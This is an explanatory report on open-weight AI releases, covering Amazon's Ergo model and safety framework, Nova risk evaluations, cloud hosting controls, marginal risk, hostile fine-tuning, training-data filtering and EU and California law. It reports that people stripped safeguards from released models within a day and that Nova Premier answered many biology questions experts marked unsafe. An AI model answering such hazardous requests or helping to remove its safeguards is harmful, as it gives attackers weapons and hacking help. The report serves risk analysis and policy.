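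Amazon seems to have opened the model for commercial reasons. Matt Wood, a senior AWS executive, said there was a gap in the market for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, adds that Amazon can give the model away and still earn money by running it. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) cites the mediocre results of Amazon's earlier closed models and growing competition among open ones.

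The licence fits this explanation because it protects Amazon's business of hosting the model. Anyone may use, alter and sell Ergo, but a company that offers it to others through an API needs a separate contract if its revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. Cornelißen notes that this means the revenue of the whole corporate group, not just what it earns from Ergo. Amazon's main competitors in cloud computing are far above that limit. A bank of any size can use Ergo in its own software without a separate contract.

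Google and Meta open their weaker models and keep their best ones closed. Amazon has done nearly the opposite by keeping Nova closed and opening Ergo, which is almost certainly better at programming than any Nova model. If fear of misuse had driven the decision, Amazon would have had more reason to open an old Nova model than the newer, more capable Ergo. Ergo might know less biology than Nova, which would be a safety reason to open only Ergo. A simpler explanation is that Amazon had lost interest in most of Nova and had little to gain from opening it.

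The licence also forbids bypassing Ergo's safeguards. According to Cornelißen, altered versions that bypassed them were circulating on Hugging Face by 2 December, one day after the release.

### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its rules for dangerous models in February 2025, in time for an international AI summit in Paris. Amazon sets one threshold for each of three dangers:

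| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Give a non-expert enough expert-level, interactive instruction to produce and deploy a weapon reliably |
| Cyberattacks | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks |

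For the first two, the model must also provide "material uplift" over publicly available research and tools. Amazon doesn't set a numerical threshold for uplift. A competitor's open-weight model is arguably a publicly available tool, so Amazon's rules could share the weakness of Meta's 2025 framework, under which one careless release makes the next look harmless because it adds little to what is already public.

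Amazon promises two rounds of tests. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most the model can do, and if the model reaches a threshold, a "safeguards evaluation" checks whether Amazon's protections are good enough. Amazon promises not to deploy the model until they are. The team that finds a problem reports it to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders make the final decision, and nobody outside Amazon can block a launch.

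Amazon's framework has no separate rule for open weights. Some of the safeguards it lists, such as filters and an incident response team, work only for a closed model. Removing dangerous material from the training data would also make a downloaded copy safer, and training the model to resist malicious fine-tuning might too. But Amazon promises security measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights of any model that reaches a threshold. Read strictly, this rules out an open release of such a model, as Microsoft's rules do. Below the thresholds, Amazon can publish weights under the same conditions that apply to offering a model through an API.

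### The tests of Nova Premier in 2025

Amazon published its first full evaluation under these rules in July 2025, for Nova Premier, then its most capable model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) concluded that the model was safe for public release, although some of the results are less reassuring than that conclusion.

Amazon first used automatic tests for biology. Premier correctly answered 84 per cent of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, against 82 per cent for its predecessor, Nova Pro. The gap was larger in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where Premier scored 48 per cent and Nova Pro 34 per cent.

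Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then put 120 questions to the model, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three experts scored each answer blind, though Krishna and colleagues do not specify what was hidden from them. Premier refused 17 per cent of the questions outright, partly deflected another 18 per cent and answered the other 78 questions directly, including 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Krishna and colleagues put the failure rate at 61 per cent, which implies that the experts had marked about 72 questions this way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

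Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. That supports Amazon's decision, but only narrowly. The exercise had no control group working without the model, so it could not measure uplift, which the threshold concerns. It also covered only biology, although the threshold includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

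Premier showed more knowledge of computer security than Nova Pro but solved no more of the 40 public hacking challenges used to test it. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to write malware that would escape detection and to find flaws in old versions of open-source programs, and reported that its guardrails held.

In one of the 40 challenges, Amazon's content filters stopped the model before it had finished its attack. Testing with filters on measures what customers can do with a closed model, but it can underestimate what the model can do without filters. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that Premier left other attacks unfinished because of its safety training. If so, someone who removed that training might get further. It would be more reassuring if Premier wasn't able to finish them, but the challenge results don't show which explanation is right.

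The outside evaluators had a limited role. Amazon sent the questions and the model's answers to Nemesys and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and asked for their final assessment. METR covered automated AI research, and had also given Amazon feedback on the framework while Amazon was writing it. This is better than no outside check, but an evaluator who mainly reads answers a company has collected cannot easily find out how the model would have answered different questions.

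### The tests of Nova 2.0 Lite in 2026

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) is the newest published evaluation of a Nova model. It fixed one of the earlier problems. Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants that covered all four kinds of weapon.

Nemesys found that the model stayed below the overall threshold but meaningfully helped participants with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring radiological topics more closely. The report omits the scores, the size of the improvement and the number of people in each group, so other scientists can't judge how close the model came to the threshold.

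Amazon could respond this way only because it runs the model itself. To publish the weights, it would have needed to show that the model's uplift without filters was tolerable.

Nova 2.0 Lite also correctly answered 29 per cent of the questions in a test of practical virology, compared with 30 per cent for Premier and an average of about 22 per cent for expert virologists with internet access. Answering written questions about laboratory problems is easier than guiding a beginner through the work, but the result suggests that missing knowledge is no longer the main limit on such models.

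To assess the model's hacking ability, testers connected it to simulated company networks on Hack The Box, which Meta and Google had also used. The model first worked alone, then with hints where it had failed, and finally alongside a human. Amazon reports a marginal improvement in attacks on cloud systems, within 10 per cent of what people managed without the model, and concludes that Nova 2.0 Lite did not cross the threshold. In one passage, Amazon sets that threshold at enabling a "non-expert", while the framework sets it at enabling a "moderately skilled" person, which a model can do more easily. A later passage uses the framework's wording, so the difference may be a slip.

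These results shouldn't be applied to Ergo, a different model that is far stronger at programming and that outsiders can retrain. Amazon's framework commits the company to publishing information about each frontier model's safety evaluation in connection with the launch.

### What a cloud company can do about other people's models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all distribute Muse Spark Open, which competes with their own models. They earn money if customers run it on their clouds, and a company that refused to carry a popular model would lose those customers to another cloud provider.

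Hosting also gives a cloud company some of the control that Meta gave up. How much depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the host can know | What the host can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the host's API | The account, the payments, and each request as it arrives | A single request or the whole account |
| On machines that the customer rents and controls | The account, the payments and the amount of computing | The rental |
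| On the customer's own machines | At most, who downloaded the weights | Nothing |

If a criminal gang uses one of Meta's open-weight models through a cloud host's API to write thousands of fraudulent messages, the host can notice the pattern, close the account and give the police the payment details, none of which Meta can do. If the gang instead rents bare machines and installs the model there, the gang looks to the host much like any other customer using a lot of computing power.

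The cloud companies' terms mostly allow, rather than require, them to act against misuse. AWS's acceptable use policy, for example, forbids customers to use its services for illegal or fraudulent activity. It allows AWS to investigate violations and disable whatever breaks the rules, but doesn't commit AWS to looking for violations.

Privacy protections also limit how much misuse a cloud host can detect. According to Cornelißen, AWS says that Bedrock does not store customers' data or train on it. Automatic filters can still check each request as it passes through, but without stored requests it is harder to recognise an attack spread over hundreds of harmless-looking ones. In its framework, Amazon also advertises computers with "confidential computing properties", a technology meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading the data. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want these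 protections, but the protections also hide the rare customer who is planning a crime, and a host can't remove them for that customer alone without knowing who it is.

The makers of open-weight models could require more of the companies that host them. Ergo's licence already requires larger hosting companies to sign a contract with Amazon, and Amazon could use that contract to make them verify customers and report serious misuse. This would work only on companies that obey the licence, but large hosts generally do because Amazon could sue them. A gang could still move to a small or careless host. It would need only one that doesn't check customers, and Meta names seven companies, besides the three big clouds, that offer Muse Spark Open through an API.

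It could also avoid hosts altogether if it had the hardware. For now, that is hard with Ergo. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, and Cornelißen reports that it needs at least four or eight of the latest data-centre chips, depending on the type. Most people would have to rent those chips, which gives a host a chance to notice them. But this may change, because Ergo would fit in the memory of the two desktop Macs that can run Muse Spark Open, and could run on them once somebody writes the software.

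## Tests and decision rules for releasing the weights of a capable model

Licences and cloud hosts give only patchy control over a model once its weights are public, so most of the protection must come from the decision whether to publish them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all base that decision partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already available. This test is sound for a single release, but it can mislead when many companies publish one model after another.

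### Marginal risk and how it adds up

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the company publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't:

marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance this year of a cyberattack costing $1 billion, and that publishing a certain model would raise it to 2.1 per cent. Expected harm rises from $20 million to $21 million, so the marginal risk is $1 million, an increase of 5 per cent. Marginal risk can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness this way, by comparison with closed models and other existing technology. Without that comparison, people would count information that anyone can find in a library as a risk of the model.

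The comparison starts afresh with each release. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 edition that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable. If ten companies each release a model that raises the risk by 5 per cent over the last, the total risk is 1.05^10, or about 1.63 times the original. In the example, expected harm would rise from $20 million to nearly $33 million.

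Companies could avoid this by measuring from a fixed starting point. If they agreed to tolerate a total increase of 20 per cent, three such releases would stay within the limit (15.8 per cent) and a fourth would exceed it (21.6 per cent). Meta's and Google's current rules partly do this, because some of their thresholds compare a model with a world without frontier or generative AI. But the fourth company would have to withhold a model that adds no more than each of the others did, and withholding it would be pointless if a fifth company ignored the agreement.

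The problem is worse when two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, because each can argue that the other's release makes its own nearly harmless. The marginal risk of each release is then close to zero, although together they may do a lot of damage. Marginal risk is a useful measure of what one company's decision will change, but a poor basis for a rule that every company follows.

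The added risk from releasing a model is also hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues say that estimating it is complex and depends on context, and Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The range of publicly available models changes every few weeks. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a common index to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. By this measure, the gap has fluctuated without clearly closing.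 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates the gap at about four months. Open models are presumably further behind the best models that laboratories have not released.

General scores can hide large differences in dangerous skills. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3, the previous version, failed to hijack the target in all 41 attempts in a test of exploiting software flaws. Hijacking the target is the most serious result in that test, and the strongest models achieved it in 20 of 41 attempts on average. Yet K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights were released.

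The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability more closely. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a gap of 6 to 7 months in October, based on an index of hacking tests. Some models' scores in that index rest on only a few results. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the new Kimi with a model Anthropic had released in June under tight restrictions.

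| Source and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, attack on a simulated company network, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
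| Mantell and Stewart, hacking index, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three new simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap between closed models and those anyone can download has broadly held, while the downloadable models have become more capable. Their increased capability matters more for safety. A constant five-month lag matters little while closed models are harmless, but once closed models can break into company networks, anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same five months later.

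Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tests, and testers did not have to trick or alter it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had tried to make the model less dangerous by reducing its ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. That reduction may have been real, since breaking into a network takes other skills too, but the model was evidently still capable of attacks. AISI's networks are simulations, and neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest one.

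### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

A lag of several months is useful if defenders act during it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic backed the programme with more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

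Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and caused no catastrophe when it launched. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

The head start seems to have lasted about seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. So by 4 November, anyone with the hardware could probably run a similarly capable model without Anthropic's safeguards.

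It is hard to tell whether seven months was enough. In late October, so many critical software flaws became public that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats this as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he also guesses that much more repair work was happening behind the scenes. We would expect a surge in disclosed flaws whether attackers were winning or defenders were finally clearing a backlog.

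Anthropic's delay had a clearer safety purpose than DeepMind's six-month embargo on papers, because Anthropic had told particular people what to fix during it. The same approach would help less in biology, where defences take longer to build.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Testing a model as released shows only the minimum an attacker could get out of it, because an attacker can retrain it. To estimate the maximum, testers have to retrain the model as an attacker would. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI had postponed the release, citing safety.

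OpenAI's researchers trained versions of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology, with web browsing, and at hacking challenges. They then compared these with other open and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's own closed frontier model on questions about practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting experiments. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

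OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add to open models' abilities in biology. But the retrained versions stayed below the level it classes as "high" capability, and it released gpt-oss.

Meta's Llama 3 studies and Google's Gemma reports lacked this kind of test. The result is less reassuring than it looks, though, because much of the reassurance comes from other open models already being about as capable, and their makers may have tested them far less carefully. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

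The test also measured what OpenAI could achieve in 2025, with the methods and budget it chose. Training methods have improved since then, and people still download gpt-oss-120b millions of times a month. Moonshot's Kimi models show how much difference later training can make. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, mostly by training it further. K3's weights were already public, so another well-funded group could in principle have done the same, for any purpose.

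### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

People have quickly removed the safeguards from downloaded Llama and Gemma models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to make trained refusals harder to remove and to make models "unlearn" dangerous facts, but so far modest retraining usually undoes both.

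Filtering the training data is more promising, because an attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never learned. In a 2025 experiment called *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material that could help with biological weapons. The filter worked in stages, checking only suspicious documents more closely, and used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the finished models on the missing subject.

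The filtered models resisted this about ten times better than models with defences added after training, and they did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents. Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering may weaken some of a model's useful abilities, which seems likely if the useful and dangerous knowledge come from the same textbooks.

A model trained on filtered data can still read and reason about dangerous information if a user supplies the relevant papers or connects it to a search engine. Filtering therefore hinders people who wouldn't know what to look up more than it hinders a trained biologist. An attacker with enough data and computing power could also train the model on what was filtered out.

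Filtering hasn't always worked, either. OpenAI's researchers tried a version of it on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that the details of the filter matter, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many weights as O'Brien's models, and a larger model might piece together a dangerous answer from harmless information. A developer may discover this only at the end of a long and expensive training run.

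So far, filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of science but works badly for narrow topics or for habits such as rudeness. It is doubtful that it will work for hacking, because attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as defending it. Hacking is also where the best open-weight models now have the most clearly demonstrated dangerous ability. For biology, where the harm would be hardest to repair, a developer planning an open release has good reason to filter.

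Some researchers are trying a variation in which the developer confines certain abilities to separate parts of the model during training and leaves those parts out of the public version. A company could still sell the full model to vetted customers. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale.

### The case for openness

Defenders need good tools as much as attackers do, and the privacy and independence that Zuckerberg claimed for open-weight models are especially useful in an emergency. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. In AISI's July tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost about $6 for each hacking task it solved reliably, compared with $15 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6.

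Attackers get the same tool at the same price, and they may also benefit from the security fixes themselves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 analysed Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. It found ways to attack six versions of the browser that still lacked the fixes, for about $1,000 each. The defensive argument for release is therefore strongest for a model somewhat behind the leading closed ones, once defenders have had time to search the same software with a stronger model.

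Independent research is a more solid benefit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave outside scientists a nearly state-of-the-art model to study, and AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research. A company could instead give vetted scientists access to a closed model, or let them work with it in a controlled environment without taking a copy. Both are worth doing, but the company would choose its own critics and could end their access if the results became embarrassing.

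The last argument is that a few companies shouldn't control a technology that everyone will depend on. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. These are excellent uses of open AI, but hardly anyone wants to withhold such models. The dispute is about the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train and few people can afford to run. Those companies can also change their minds about openness, as Meta did when it kept Muse Wonder closed.

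Releasing a model's weights also gives power to people who will abuse it. *Open Technical Problems* reports that altered open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

The benefits to research and the risk of concentrated power are strong reasons for the world to have good open-weight models, but much weaker reasons to release any particular model this month rather than in six months. A delay harms researchers and small companies far less than permanent secrecy would, and it is most useful when somebody uses the time to prepare.

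### Four rules for deciding

**Staged release** is the oldest proposal. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists it among its recommended controls, along with firm decisions at each major step on whether to proceed. Z.AI used staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

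At each stage the company has to measure how people actually misuse the model, and decide beforehand what would make it stop. The rule fails if the company has already settled on releasing the weights. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it promised the weights by 4 November, so it had 11 days to discover a problem and would have had to break a public promise if it found one. The early stages also reveal little about the worst misuse, because somebody who intends to strip out the safeguards has no reason to expose their plans through a monitored API when the weights are coming anyway.

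**Tiers tied to tested criteria** would make the form of release depend on a model's test results. Özcan and colleagues would let most models stay open. If a model crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only scientists with verified credentials could apply to download the weights, much as they now apply to the UK Biobank for medical records. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they can't copy it. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

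The company would have to test its model against specific threats and present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe. But the tests may not be able to support such a case. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic admitted the same month that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. If companies took the burden of proof seriously, the most capable models might never qualify for an open release. Companies also have no agreed thresholds, so two of them could put the same model in different tiers. And in the middle tier, they would hand out complete copies of the model, as Meta did with the first LLaMA.

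**Profiles of likely attackers** are meant to keep developers honest when they test a model. James Zhang proposes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* that a developer should write down which attackers it is worried about before testing, just as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Each profile covers technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. The developer would then have to measure what attackers who fit the profile can do with the model.

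Meta's hacking study for Llama 3 shows why it would help to state the assumed attacker in advance. Its novices had one hour with the model, a limit few real criminals would face. If Meta had described this attacker beforehand, readers would have seen at once that the result was weak evidence about a gang with six months. However, a company can choose a convenient attacker. Profiles also treat attackers separately, whereas Tse and colleagues stress that amateurs can download copies whose safeguards a professional team has removed. Zhang doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so a company could follow the scheme perfectly and still not know whether to release the weights.

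**The November 2026 framework** by Tse and colleagues does try to answer that. It asks a developer to judge four things together: where and how people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The developer must assess the model's abilities after hostile retraining, with full access to the weights. Because nobody can monitor an open-weight model, it should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The result places the model in one of three zones:

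| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even for versions that somebody has maliciously retrained | Publish the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users or an API |
| Red | The model crosses a line such as serious help with biological threats | Suspend the release and reassess |

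The green test is admirably strict because it ignores any safeguard that a user could remove. But the framework gives no formula or figure for combining the four judgements, and calls for a "holistic" view instead. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore easily justify rating its own model green. Society's resilience is especially hard to estimate for weights that will circulate in every country, including those with the weakest defences.

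The amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, and one well below them needs only a light check. This saves effort on harmless models, but it repeats the mistake of judging models against a moving baseline. As closed models improve, the rule requires less testing of the same open model, although that model can do just as much damage as before.

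Tse and colleagues have partly anticipated this problem. They want developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up, and to move the threshold if so. This is the right remedy, but a developer can review only its own decisions, and most of the accumulated risk comes from models that other companies have published.

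## What the law asks of a company that releases weights

Unlike a company's review of its own releases, a law can hold every developer to the same rule. The European Union and California have rules for makers of advanced AI models. Most require disclosure, though the EU can also order a model off its market. Since June 2026, the US government has also invited some companies to submit models for testing.

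### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task. The European Commission's *General FAQ* normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Putting weights up for download counts as offering the model.

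| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
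| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Does not apply | Applies |

The exemptions from documentation in Article 53 of the Act save a company that opens a model some administration but little else. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The licence must let people use, alter and share the model, and the developer can't charge for it. These conditions make some of the exempted documentation unnecessary, because anyone building on the model can examine it directly.

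A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, which roughly means it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

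Some of these duties suit open models poorly. Protecting a model against theft achieves little once anyone can download it. Hostile testing matters more, but the Commission's FAQ doesn't specify whether testers must retrain the model as an attacker would. People who fine-tune a model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its own rules.

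### Muse Spark Open and a small Gemma model

Muse Spark Open is clearly general-purpose. It also seems to be on the EU market, since Kitson notes that the Dutch company Nebius hosts it.

Meta's new licence probably rules out the open-source exemption, although Kitson presents the release as fitting the Act's exemptions. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines don't treat a licence as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence has such a requirement above 700 million users. The new licence also limits commercial use, and if it includes a similar clause or requires anyone to pay a fee, Meta must provide the full documentation, however safe the model is.

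Whether the model poses systemic risk depends partly on how much computing went into training it, which Meta does not appear to have published. A common rule of thumb is that basic training takes six operations per weight in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. If the model uses all 816 billion weights at once, training on about 2 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. If it uses only a twentieth of them at once, as Amazon's Ergo does, it would take about 41 trillion tokens. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so the newer model is probably over the threshold too.

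Meta could still argue that Muse Spark Open is well behind the most advanced models. That would be awkward because Meta advertises it as the most capable American open-weight model, though both claims could be true. It is unclear whether Meta has notified the Commission or made this argument.

A Gemma 4 model with, say, 4 billion weights is a much easier case. Training it on about 4 trillion tokens would reach 10^23 operations, so it probably counts as general-purpose. Reaching 10^25 would take more than 400 trillion tokens, which is implausible. Its Apache 2.0 licence satisfies the Commission's conditions, and Google publishes the weights and a technical report. Google would therefore owe only the copyright policy and the summary of training data, unless the Commission designated the model. The exact amount of computing is unknown, and Google might not claim the exemption, since it has to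 write the same documents for Gemini anyway.

Specialised models such as AlphaFold 3 and VALL-E 2 probably fall outside these rules because they aren't general-purpose. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a separate rule, in force since August 2026, that requires systems generating audio, images, video or text to put a machine-readable mark on their output. Audio from a new version of VibeVoice, Microsoft's voice generator, might need such a mark in Europe.

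### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with the Act if it refuses the code. A company that hasn't signed must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which seems less certain than following a code the Commission has already approved. Kaplan's complaint about scope is more reasonable, because a company should not have to promise more than the law requires. But Meta could say which measures it rejects and what it does instead.

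Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gives the regulators' general reply that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). This may be true for hospitals and banks choosing a supplier, but it is less convincing for a developer deciding whether to publish weights for free, who has to comply with the rules and gets little of the benefit.

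The duties for model makers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 4 and Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

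### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, a threshold that all four companies easily exceed.

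Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as this report. If SB 53 covers Muse Spark Open, the card Meta published with it had to contain those summaries, and a promise to publish them later would not have been enough.

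SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes offering it for download. Sharing a model mainly so that outsiders can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so the early steps of a staged release don't necessarily trigger the report. Developers must also describe how they protect weights, but only unreleased ones.

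The law also avoids part of the moving-baseline problem in the companies' own rules. When deciding what counts as a catastrophic risk, a developer may disregard information that people can easily find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous answers on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same ones.

SB 53 mainly makes voluntary promises enforceable. If Meta released a frontier model that it had promised in its framework to withhold, California's attorney general could sue. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company of Meta's size. A company can also change its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

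A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor, but it has the same weakness because it also targets only the largest models.

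### From studying open weights to exempting them

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also called for a study of open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

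President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan went further than the NTIA by encouraging open models, but left each release decision to the developer.

The government became more cautious about closed models in 2026. In June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The government gets 30 days for its review, less than some in the industry had expected, according to PBS. Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft in May because he feared it would slow American companies.

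In August the White House told companies which models it wanted to test. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the request covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open-weight models from American companies. Google would probably have to take part, while Meta might not.

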